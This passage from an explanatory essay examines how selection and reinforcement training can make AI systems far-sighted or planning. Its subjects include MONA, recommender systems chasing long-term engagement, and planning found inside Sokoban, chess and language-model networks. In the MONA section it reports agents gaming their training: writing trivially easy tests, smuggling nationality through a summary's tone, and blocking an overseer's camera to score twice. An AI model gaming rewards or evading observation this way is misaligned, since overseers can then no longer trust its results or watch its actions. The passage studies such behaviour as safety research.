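More accurate recommenders might change their users more for reasons unrelated to selection, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Recommenders under selection had shifted their users more than the others when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was low. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners respond to the incentive. The shift in users could also partly explain the higher accuracy, since a recommender can more easily score above 60% once its audience has narrowed to one type of user.

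The simulation's rules guaranteed that recommendations would change users, so the experiment shows only that selection increased the change. This increase depended on the settings, and it appeared when the user types started out about equally common and the audience's make-up changed faster than individual interests. The simulation does not measure how large the effect would be in a deployed recommender.

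### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*. With 100 learners, for example, there are 100 copies of the environment, and the learners rotate through them after each step. The benefit of cooperating goes to the next learner to arrive, so there is little incentive to cooperate, and even less if the two learners are competing to be selected.

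Context swapping reduced both cooperation and distorted predictions to nearly the levels seen in learners without selection. While it was in use, no Q-learner cooperated most of the time. It worked least well with 10 learners and an interval of one step, where cooperation was still as high as 20%.

Moving recommenders between copies of the environment failed in the news simulation. Under selection, users' interests still drifted about as fast and as far as before, and recommenders without selection learned less well. This is probably because the audiences in different copies developed different tastes, so a recommender that moved to a new copy had learned to predict the wrong readers.

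Competing companies would have even more trouble using this remedy. A business could rotate its own models among groups of customers, but it would hardly hand its customers over to a competitor every month. In most markets, whoever invests in a customer relationship keeps much of the benefit, and context swapping works by preventing this.

### Far-sighted behaviour without a plan

These experiments support step 1, at least when the benefits of patience arrive soon, but they give no evidence for step 2. In the game, a learner's whole policy is one number that sets how often it defects. The learner has no record of the last round and no model of the next one, so it can't compare possible futures. Selection produced far-sighted behaviour by copying the numbers of learners that happened to do well, much as it produced the seedling that bends towards the light.

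The news recommender comes closer to step 3, because it gained influence over its readers. Its network was larger, with 100 units in a single hidden layer, but it was trained only to predict the next click, and nothing in the results requires it to have planned. (Other researchers have found planning inside much larger networks.)

The learners in the experiment acted for the future without planning, but a model could also plan while being short-sighted about results. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that a language model trained to predict the next word of a chess commentary may have to work out how the game will go several moves ahead. It can do this while placing no value on anything beyond its next prediction.

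*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, by one of the experiment's designers, later suggested running the game on language models. The test is meant for training methods, not for finished models, and a model trained on a lot of text about cooperation might cooperate simply by imitating people. The preferred version of the proposal would therefore train the model further on the game itself, with rewards for the current round only, and treat cooperation after that as fairly strong evidence of a dangerous model. Even then, a capable model might recognise the test, since the original paper is probably in its training data.

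### Keeping learners short-sighted

Developers who want a myopic system usually want it to be useful over many steps as well. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a project at Google DeepMind, tried to get both by moving the foresight out of the learner and into an overseer. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise the sum of its present and future rewards. MONA trains each action only on

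$$r^{I} + r^{A}$$

where *r<sup>I</sup>* is the immediate reward and *r<sup>A</sup>* is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. In the game against one's past self, an overseer who added anything over 1/2 for cooperating would get cooperation from a completely myopic learner.

MONA is meant to prevent cheating that takes several steps, where an early action sets up a reward that the developers never intended. In one test, a language model first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, which made the code easier to get right. In another test, a model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decide from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the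 right answer. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. MONA prevented both kinds of cheating.

The third test was a small grid in which a simulated agent is supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. If it blocks the camera first, it can push in two boxes and score twice. The longer the horizon over which Farquhar and colleagues optimised the agent, the more likely it was to block the camera. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used data released by the original team to confirm the difference between ordinary training and MONA. The agent cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary training and never under MONA, where it did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

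Heath also replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. The best version produced no cheating either, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. This is only weak evidence that imperfect overseers are safe, because those training runs were hundreds of times shorter than the originals and an agent that rarely achieves anything has few chances to cheat.

MONA depends on keeping real outcomes out of the overseer's approval. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan test on the decisions a second, fixed model made from each summary, the smuggling came back. Selection could probably reintroduce outcomes too. If a company trained several models with MONA, kept the one with the best results and built the next generation from it, it would favour whatever produced those results, including any long-range effects the training had ignored. A single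 choice among five models might have little effect, but the effects would add up over many generations.

Competition also discourages the use of MONA. Farquhar and colleagues expect it to earn less measured reward than ordinary training, because it gives up both good and bad strategies that the overseer can't understand. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. In the programming test, the model trained with MONA wrote better code, as a separate set of tests confirmed, but its measured score was lower, so a customer who saw only the measured scores would have chosen the model that cheated.

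## Recommender systems that came to optimise long-term use

YouTube's recommender picks the videos that appear on the home page and beside the video a person is watching. In the early 2010s it mostly ranked videos by how well they attracted clicks. Engineers later trained it to increase minutes watched, and then to count what people watched afterwards. Short-video apps made similar changes. Step 1 of the conjecture predicts this kind of change for a commercial service. It is less clear whether competition caused the change, or whether the longer horizon led the recommender to plan.

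### From clicks to minutes

In 2012, YouTube announced that its suggestions would favour videos that kept people watching over videos that people clicked on and abandoned. It noted that the average household still watched several hours of television a day, and that more viewing could mean more revenue for its partners. Later that year, YouTube made the same change to its search ranking.

Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that YouTube's views fell back to about their level of a year earlier after the change, while average viewing per video rose from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. It also reported that total viewing time fell, whereas YouTube said it rose immediately. The change would have failed a test based on views, so managers first had to decide that viewing time was the better measure.

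Covington and Adams (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, describe the neural networks that YouTube used a few years later. One of them predicted how long a user would watch each video. As *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017) explains, training gave each click a weight equal to the time the user then spent watching. Suppose YouTube shows a video *N* = 1,000 times and gets *k* = 20 clicks, each followed by 5 minutes of viewing. If *T<sub>i</sub>* is the viewing time after click *i* and *x* is the network's output, the network learns

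$$e^{x} \approx \frac{\sum_i T_i}{N-k} = \frac{100}{980} \approx 0.102$$

This is close to the true average of 0.1 minutes per showing, because clicks are rare.

A prediction like this doesn't count anything the user watches after the video. YouTube had promised in 2012 to count "successive views" too, but Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) still described the home page's ranking as myopic in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*.

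### Crediting later visits

By then, YouTube was already using reinforcement learning in an earlier stage of the process, which narrows millions of videos down to a shortlist. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, trained a network to assign each video *a* a probability *π*(*a* | *s*), given a summary *s* of the user's history. Leaving out a correction for data that older recommenders had collected, training moves the network's parameters *θ* in the direction

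$$\sum_t R_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad R_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

Each recommendation becomes more likely in proportion to *R<sub>t</sub>*, the sum of the rewards *r* from that video and later ones over the next 4 to 10 hours, discounted by *γ* for delay.

In live tests comparing randomly chosen groups of users, correcting this system to account for YouTube showing many videos at once raised viewing time by 0.85%. Both groups' recommenders had the same reward, so this figure does not measure the value of a longer horizon.

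Ie and colleagues ran a more informative test. They kept the production network's structure and inputs and replaced its estimate of immediate engagement with an estimate of long-term value, called *Q*. When a user clicked on a video at time *t*<sub>1</sub> and next visited the home page at time *t*<sub>2</sub>, the network learned to predict

$$\text{engagement now} + \gamma^{(t_2-t_1)/c}\sum_i p_i\,Q_i$$

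The sum runs over the videos on the next page, where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the chance that the user picks video *i*, *Q<sub>i</sub>* is that video's estimated long-term value, and *c* sets how quickly later viewing loses weight. Because each estimate includes the estimates for the next visit, credit gradually passes back from later visits to earlier ones. Over three weeks, users who received these recommendations had significantly more engagement time per session than users of the myopic version.

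With invented numbers, three videos show how much the choice of objective can matter:

| Video | Chance of a click | Minutes watched if clicked | Extra minutes later that week | Expected minutes now | Expected minutes over the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity clip | 10% | 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Documentary | 5% | 12 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| First guitar lesson | 4% | 10 | 30 | 0.40 | 1.60 |

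The clip is best for clicks, the documentary for immediate watch time and the guitar lesson for watch time over the week. If the system counted only the next few hours, the lesson would often lose. For example, if the documentary's two extra minutes came the same evening, the lesson would need more than 7.5 of its 30 extra minutes that evening to beat it.

YouTube has kept this approach. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a deployed system that optimises long-term satisfaction directly, whereas most earlier work had adjusted the settings of a hand-designed formula. In 2026, the model that ranked the videos shown beside the one playing still estimated long-term value, using rewards based on users' behaviour within a session.

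### Return visits as the target

Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) trained a recommender at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, to shorten the gaps between a user's sessions (*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*). With their discount factor of 0.95, the tenth gap counts 63% as much as the first. Separate models predict eight responses to each video, such as liking it or following its maker, and the recommender sets the weight of each prediction. The app then shows the six videos with the highest weighted totals.

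In a simulation based on Kuaishou data, a simple version of the system that counted only the time until a user's next visit brought users back after 2.00 days on average. Counting the gaps between later visits as well reduced this to 1.96 days. A live test then compared the full system with a search method that firms widely use to set a recommender's weights. After about 100 days, the full system's users opened the app 0.45% more often, and it had 0.2% more daily users.

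A firm can also pursue return visits without reinforcement learning. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a Pinterest system that favours items a user is likely to save and come back to. Google Research's *Minmin Chen* page describes a related approach, where researchers identified user behaviour that predicted more frequent visits over five months and then rewarded a recommender for producing it.

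The gains are usually small. *ConAlign* (2026), another Kuaishou project, notes that most changes to a mature recommender have a negligible or negative effect on long-term engagement. But the apps have so many users that small gains matter. In *SWIM* (2026), a new way of choosing lists of videos raised the time people spent on Kuaishou by 0.35% and a measure of seven-day retention by 0.05%. Kuaishou has over 400 million daily users, who spend more than two hours a day on it, so a 0.35% increase for all of them would come to about 25 seconds a day each, or 2.8 million hours in total.

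Users' time is a resource, but gathering it is the task these systems' owners gave them, so their success doesn't support step 3.

### Whether the systems change what people want

Like the recommenders in the simulated news service, a real one can increase its reward by changing its users, but only if the changes affect their behaviour within its time horizon. In Chen and colleagues' system, the reward goes up if a video gets someone interested in chess and they watch chess all evening, but not if a change in taste takes a year to affect what they watch.

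Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, developed a way to predict such changes before a recommender goes live. They model how users' preferences respond to recommendations, define which shifts count as safe, and penalise a recommender for causing any other shifts. One of their standards for safety is what a user would have come to prefer if the recommendations had been random. They tested myopic and reinforcement-learning recommenders on simulated users, and the penalty kept preferences significantly closer to the safe ones. These results show that the problem can arise and that a penalty can reduce it, at least when the model of users is good, but they don't show how often real services have the problem.

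*Recency Dropout for Recurrent Recommender Systems* (2022) reports that the benefit of a new recommender kept growing during a four-week test on a live service with billions of users, and interprets this as users changing in response to the recommender. The result only hints at such a change, because the recommender also kept learning from new data during the test, which could explain some of the growth. Users may also have learned that the home page was worth checking, which is a change of habit more than of taste.

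Other results count against the idea that firms keep users by narrowing their tastes. The change in *ConAlign* improved retention and increased the number of topics users engaged with. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) cites a YouTube experiment that made home-page recommendations more varied. More people watched something each day, and the effect grew over more than four months.

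These tests measured what people watched and how often they returned, which is weak evidence of what they wanted. Google's researchers have used satisfaction surveys to adjust a recommender's rewards, because what people do doesn't always match what they say they want. Surveys help only partly, because someone whose tastes have shifted towards the recommendations will probably report being satisfied with them.

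### A longer horizon with a stored policy

Little in these systems resembles planning. Chen and colleagues' network condenses a user's history into a list of numbers and finds the videos whose numbers match it best, without predicting what the user would do after watching each one. The system that Ie and colleagues tested comes closer, since it compares hundreds of videos by their estimated long-term value, but those estimates come from past viewing. If the guitar teacher deleted every lesson after the first, a planner with that information would stop recommending the first lesson for the viewing that used to follow it. The recommender would probably keep recommending it until new data lowered the estimate.

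Some newer systems compare more options at the moment of choice. In *SWIM*, one model produces about 70 possible lists of videos and another picks the one it predicts will do best. *GoalRank* (2025) describes a production system that compares hundreds of lists from tens of models. These systems plan in the sense that Google Maps plans a route, although they look only one list ahead.

Firms are also adding models that can reason. *NEXT* (2026) uses a model that processes images and text to find videos that follow sensibly from the last one, and raised watch time by 0.53% on a platform with about 100 million users. In a talk published by AI Engineer, a speaker from YouTube described adapting Google's Gemini model to make recommendations. A gain in watch time doesn't show that such models plan how to keep a user for months, though they might be able to.

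### What did the selecting

People set the criteria for all of these systems, so this is breeder selection. Sigerson and colleagues, summarising a workshop with experts from 15 platforms, report that large platforms run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. A typical experiment lasts three days to three months, but the firms care most about results over a quarter or a year.

In 200 Netflix tests, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Selection over a short period can therefore favour long-run success. A one-round score had the same effect for the learners that cooperated with themselves.

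The exceptions tend to be changes that reduce use at first and increase it later. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months. Facebook removed some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. They were more active after a month but less active after two years. Su, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, found that showing people less familiar content often looks neutral or harmful in an ordinary test because the benefits come later. In such cases a firm has to decide to wait, and testing more variants for three weeks each would not help.

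Engineers made the main changes of objective deliberately. They chose watch time and return visits because they thought these mattered to the business, then wrote training methods to increase them. Competition probably encouraged this. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* describes a later battle with Facebook, and several firms moved in the same direction. But longer viewing also brings in more advertising, so YouTube would have had a reason to pursue it even without a rival.

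Selection among variants that nobody understood played a smaller part. For example, Cai and colleagues used as their baseline a search method that tries many sets of weights, keeps those that score best and tries variations on them, without any account of why they work. Their reinforcement-learning system, which engineers had designed for retention, outperformed this baseline.

AI agents now do some of the engineers' work at YouTube. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents, built on Gemini models, that propose changes to the recommender, train the new versions and choose which ones to test on live users. Engineers supply the initial idea and review the final results. One agent searched user logs and added to the reward a signal of whether a person was actively engaging with the site. This is still redesign, because engineers can read the new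 formula and the agent has to explain each proposal. Another case was much closer to blind selection, because the agents adjusted four numbers in the reward using only the results of live tests. In two weeks they found a combination that improved both of the firm's main measures, which people had failed to do in several months.

The agents are a clearer case of planning than the recommender, because they predict which changes will help, test them and revise their proposals. Their planning is also cheap: language model fees came to about $20,000 over six months. The firm pays for the planning once per change, and the improved recommender can then answer billions of requests from its stored policy without incurring the cost *c* each time.

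## Networks that learned to plan because they were trained on results

Some neural networks have learned to plan even though their developers rewarded only results. The best-studied one plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game. But rewarding results does not always produce planning. YouTube's recommender came to serve longer-run results while still running mostly on a stored policy.

### How training resembles selection

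Ordinary training adjusts a single network instead of copying the best of a population, but it resembles selection because it keeps changes that improve results, regardless of how the network produces those results. If planning raises the score, training can produce a network that plans, even if nobody asked for one.

Evolution tries variants more or less at random, whereas training calculates which changes will help. At each step, it works out the *gradient*, which is how much the score *J* would change if each of the network's parameters (the numbers that determine what it does) changed slightly. It then moves all the parameters *θ* at once in the direction that helps:

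$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\,\nabla J(\theta)$$

where *η* sets the size of the step. With a million parameters, this is far more efficient than waiting for a lucky mutation. But training, like evolution, moves by small improvements, so it may never arrive at a planning procedure that is useless until it is nearly complete.

### The argument that training could produce an optimiser

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) argued that training might produce a network that itself searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well by some internal standard. Such a network is called a *mesa-optimiser*, meaning a learned optimiser. A bottle cap, the paper's contrasting example, keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so, because its designer did the searching. Training can also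 do all the searching in advance and leave the network with a set of finely tuned rules.

They expected varied tasks to favour a learned optimiser. Suppose training has a total effort *P* to spend and the network will face *N* situations that each need different rules. Training has to divide its tuning among all *N*, whereas a network that searches can put its whole effort *x* into whichever situation arises. If it costs *f(x)* to build a network capable of that much search, the total effort that benefits each situation is

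$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

With invented values of *P* = 10,000 and *f(x)* = *x*², search adds little for 10 situations, where the best choice, *x* = 5, raises the total from 1,000 to 1,002.5. For 100 situations, the best choice, *x* = 50, raises the total from 100 to 125. For 200, all the training effort should go into search, which doubles the total from 50 to 100. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. Its most doubtful assumption is probably that the situations have nothing in common, since a few good rules often cover many cases.

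Limited memory for stored rules should also favour search, because a general method for solving mazes takes less space than a list of every turn in a long maze. To search, the network also needs time to compute, and a way to keep intermediate results helps it use that time. A penalty on computing time would instead favour rules prepared in advance. Some tasks never need a planner, such as noughts and crosses, which can be played perfectly with a few simple rules.

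These conditions fit the earlier comparison of planners with habit-followers, because variety raises *p*, the share of situations in which a habit fails, and plentiful computing time lowers *c*, the cost of planning. Hubinger and colleagues also suggested making learned optimisers less likely by building many narrow AI services, much as Drexler proposed.

### A puzzle player that benefits from time to think

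In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the level is lost. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a network design for the game. It is *model-free*, meaning it has no built-in model of the game for predicting what a move would do. But it has time to compute and a memory, because it runs its layers several times before each move and carries its internal state over to the next.

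*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes training a network of this design with 1.29 million parameters. The network gained 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and lost 0.1 for every step. When the researchers let it compute for six steps before its first move, its success rate rose by 4.7%. The extra time helped most on levels with long solutions. It mainly prevented early mistakes, such as pushing the first box onto a target too soon and blocking the others.

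The network had also learned to gain thinking time on its own. It sometimes walked in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, despite a penalty of 0.1 per step. The free thinking steps eliminated about three-quarters of these circles, which suggests that most of them had given the network time to think.

### Finding the plan and changing it

A player that relies on good habits, without planning, might also benefit from more time. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for plans inside a DRC network. They counted it as a planner only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

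They guessed that the network might store a plan square by square, as the direction in which it will next push a box off each square, or "never" if it won't. To test this they used a *probe*, a very simple program that tries to read one fact from a network's internal state. At each square, each layer of the network holds 32 numbers, *g*. For each of the five possible answers (up, down, left, right and never), the probe has 32 weights, *w<sub>k</sub>*, and computes

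$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

The probe gives the answer with the highest total. A second probe did the same for the player's movements. Each had only 160 weights, too few to work out a Sokoban solution, so a good answer had to come from information already in the network. As a check, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the picture of the board, and it did much worse.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on hard levels. Their box probe had an F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, of 86.4% out of a possible 100%. The probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened.

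The probes also show the plan growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, with several parts forming at once. In some levels the network begins with an obvious route, then switches to a longer one when the first turns out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues held the player still for five steps, the plan became steadily more accurate.

They then edited the plan. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They could make the network take the long route by adding the weights for "never" to its internal state along the short route, and the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long one. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with random weights.

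| Layer edited | Player takes the long route | With random weights | Box takes the long route | With random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These were simple, specially made levels. On hard standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues redirected a box as intended in only 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% if they counted a success in any direction that didn't obviously ruin the level. When they stopped editing, the network usually made a better plan and followed it. It could also plan new routes in levels where walls appeared and disappeared, which makes it goal-directed in the strict sense.

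*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism. Some parts of the network mark the squares along a path, and others extend the path one square at a time. A negative signal travels back along the path from walls and erases dead ends. If two paths compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Wiping the memory of the 59 parts that store paths cut the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for 37 other parts. The researchers had earlier found no sign that the network compares several plans before choosing one, though with low confidence. This paper shows that it does compare them, at least piece by piece.

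### Planning or many rules of thumb

A sceptic could still say that such networks follow a large set of memorised rules, such as "push the box right if there is a target to the right and no wall in between". Some networks do seem to work this way. Nikankin and colleagues found in 2025 that networks can do arithmetic with many rules of thumb instead of a general method.

A successful probe doesn't prove that a network plans. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that if a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many of its future outputs even though the model plans nothing. Researchers can test for planning better by editing the suspected plan, giving the network more time or putting it in unfamiliar situations. The Sokoban network does well on all three tests. It trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level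 after researchers made the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong. A set of memorised rules might pass one of these tests but seems unlikely to pass all three.

Poor performance in unfamiliar situations is harder to interpret. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, a 2026 study, found that language models trained on planning problems did worse on unfamiliar ones, even though their internal picture of the problem survived small changes.

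Another test is to choose problems where rules of thumb are likely to fail. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, did this with Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess program. They switched off its usual search and studied only the network that suggests moves. They started with 900,000 chess puzzles, removed those a weaker network could solve, and of the rest kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela got right.

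Researchers ran the chess network Leela on each puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then copied the internal numbers for one square from the altered run into the original. If Leela's choice of move depended on the information stored on that square, the probability it gave the right move should fall. Disrupting the square where the player would move next, after the opponent's reply, typically had an effect equivalent to lowering that probability from 50% to 13%. For the most important of the squares not directly involved, the equivalent fall was to about 37%. A probe of the network's internal numbers could also predict the player's later move with 92% accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela can process information up to seven moves ahead, although this varies a lot with the position.

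The evidence that rewarding results produces planning is weaker for Leela than for Sokoban, because Leela's network learns to match the choices of a search program that already looks ahead.

A network's later layers can also override its planning. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) identifies 8,648 hard puzzles in which Leela ranked the right move first at an intermediate layer but not in its final answer. The look-ahead worked normally, but most of these puzzles required a sacrifice and the later layers favoured safer moves. When the researchers made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. A probe or an edit may therefore reveal real planning that does not determine what the network does.

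### Planning the end of a sentence

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku prepared for upcoming rhymes, even though language models mostly learn by predicting the next word, which gives them no obvious reason to prepare for later ones. Given a line that ended in "grab it", the model represented "rabbit" internally before it wrote a second line ending in that word. When the researchers changed this representation, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed.

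Hanna and Ameisen proposed a stricter definition of planning. An internal representation counts as a plan only if it causes the model both to write a particular later word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. They tested five models from the Qwen-3 family on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The largest, with 14 billion parameters, correctly wrote "an" more than 80% of the time. Removing its internal representation of "accountant" lowered its accuracy, and strengthening the representation often corrected models' mistakes.

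This is planning one word ahead, and the same models rarely planned further. The largest model completed about 60% of couplets with a rhyme. Editing the target rhyme often changed the last word, but the rest of the line led up to the new rhyme no better than the original line did. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes information about the future that a probe can detect from information that the model demonstrably uses.

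Larger models probably plan more. Anthropic has used a newer method, which translates a model's internal activity into text, to show Claude Opus 4.6 choosing "rabbit" in advance for the same sort of couplet. There is also a theoretical reason to expect deeper networks to plan further ahead. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a search procedure that looks 1 + 2<sup>*k*−3</sup> steps ahead in a network with *k* layers, which is 5 steps for five layers and 33 for eight. It proves that a network can learn this procedure from suitable worked examples. Researchers don't yet know how much large models plan in ordinary use. Anthropic has warned that its earlier method for tracing such mechanisms captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts.

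Hanna and Ameisen suggest that next-word training may do little to encourage planning. If a model fails to prepare for the word "accountant", the training text still supplies the correct "an" before it. A model that learns from the results of its own writing has to continue from whatever it wrote, including any mistakes.

### Reasoning that grew longer

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model in roughly this way. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, a version called R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded those that were correct and in the required format. Each answer with reward *r<sub>i</sub>* then became more or less likely according to

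$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all follow the format, each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. This is closer to selection among variants than most training is, because each answer's score depends on how the others did, although there is still only one network.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew steadily to thousands of words or word fragments, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, though no one rewarded it for these behaviors. Comparing approaches before settling on one is planning in the ordinary sense, but much of the rest of its reasoning is calculation.

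DeepSeek did help the model by instructing it to reason before answering and rewarding it for putting its reasoning in a marked section. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum length of an answer after 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point. Length alone is weak evidence of better reasoning. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports that when researchers rewarded a model directly for longer answers, it wrote more but was no more accurate.

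*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) explains when training on results should favour thinking. In the paper's model, a thought brings no reward itself and doesn't change the outside world. It only switches the agent to another way of acting that it already has, and it delays the reward. If each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%, a thought has to lead to a result at least 11% better than the agent would get by acting at once.

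The agent therefore needs a better way of acting that it can switch to. Language models have many, because they learn from text in which people reason through problems. R1-Zero's training may have selected and strengthened habits of reasoning found in that text, whereas the Sokoban network had no such examples to learn from.

Hanna and Corrado also prove that a perfect policy in their model never includes a thinking step. In a ten-square corridor, their agent first learns to think before walking to the goal, but with more training it learns to walk there directly. Planning can therefore be a temporary stage before an agent learns a better policy that doesn't need it. Planning is much less likely to be temporary in competition mathematics, where nearly every problem is new and no network could store all the answers.

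Whether planning beats habit also depends on *c*, the penalty for thinking. R1-Zero's reward didn't penalise long answers, so *c* was effectively zero until an answer reached the maximum length. Circling did reduce the Sokoban network's reward, but the network seems to have circled selectively. Its plan had an F1 score of about 51% when it began to circle, compared with 68% at similar moments when it kept going. A planner that does extra thinking mainly when its plan is poor has a better chance against habit than one that incurs *c* every time.

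### Goals that end with the level

These networks are more direct evidence for step 2 than the recommenders are, but each plan covers a single puzzle, game or answer. None of the experiments shows a network keeping a goal from one task to the next or gathering resources for later use.

The Sokoban network has something like a goal of its own, which differs slightly from the one it was trained on. Its reward fell by 0.1 for every step, but Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found that its internal scoring of paths ignores their length. It takes whichever path connects a box to a target first, which is usually the shorter one, but the researchers could make it choose the longer. Hubinger and colleagues had worried about larger mismatches of this kind. In one of their examples, an agent trained in mazes where every door is red learns to seek red things instead of doors. Such an agent might go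 badly wrong in a new maze, but it still wouldn't need money or influence.

The circling is the closest any of these networks comes to resource seeking, since it gains computing time but loses a few points. Nothing suggests that the network worked out that extra time would be useful, and training could have made circling a habit. The extra time also helps only with the current level. Sokoban has nothing a player can save up and use elsewhere, so it can't be used to test whether a network that plans would start saving resources.

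## When animals evolved foresight, and what it cost them

An animal has to grow and feed its brain and, unlike the Sokoban network, it may still benefit next month from food it finds today. Animals are also the longest-running case of ecosystem selection, because for most of their history nobody chose which of them would breed. Under these conditions a few kinds of animal evolved the ability to plan but most did not, which raises the question of what planners gained and what they gave up.

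### Why an animal would keep track of the world

In 1996, Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that the function of cognition is to help an organism deal with complexity in its environment. An animal needs a way of finding food if its prey moves about, but not if its food always drifts in from the same side. *The animal sensorimotor organization* argues that environmental complexity is not enough to explain how animal cognition began, and gives more weight to how the animal's own body is organised.

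Complexity alone doesn't make cognition worthwhile, because an organism can often ignore it. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, give the example of being poisonous, which protects an animal whether or not it notices a predator. Their mathematical model compares a jellyfish that always swims fast, just in case, with one that has a touch sensor and slows down when it seems safe. In simplified notation, the jellyfish with the sensor does better if

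$$S(1-f) - Lm > c$$

where *S* is what it would save by resting whenever no predator is near, *f* is the share of those safe moments in which it flees anyway, *L* is what it would lose by missing every predator, *m* is the share of predators it misses, and *c* is the cost of the sensor.

In one of their illustrations, *S* is about 5 and *L* is 10, in units of lifetime fitness. Suppose a crude sensor lowers fitness by 1.2 before any benefit and makes each kind of mistake 27.4% of the time. The left-hand side is then 0.89, which is less than 1.2, so the jellyfish would do better without the sensor. A jellyfish that flees more readily, using the same sensor, might flee needlessly in 49% of safe moments but miss only 12% of predators. It makes more mistakes overall, but the left-hand side rises to 1.35, so the sensor is worth having.

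The first animals to use a new sense presumably had a bad version of it, but the model shows that they could still have benefited if they were biased towards the safer mistake. This bias works because some facts about the environment stay the same, such as predators being worse than wasted effort. But foresight requires much more than following a rule, which is all a jellyfish does when it flees from touch.

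### From fixed responses to imagined ones

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described foresight as developing through four kinds of creature. *Darwinian* creatures behave as their genes dictate, and only their descendants can improve. *Skinnerian* creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try things out and repeat whatever worked. *Popperian* creatures try things out in imagination first, so that, as the philosopher Karl Popper put it, their theories die in their place. *Gregorian* creatures also borrow ways of thinking from one another, above all through language. Popperian creatures are the first to plan, whereas Darwinian creatures follow a fixed policy and Skinnerian creatures follow one that they revise through experience.

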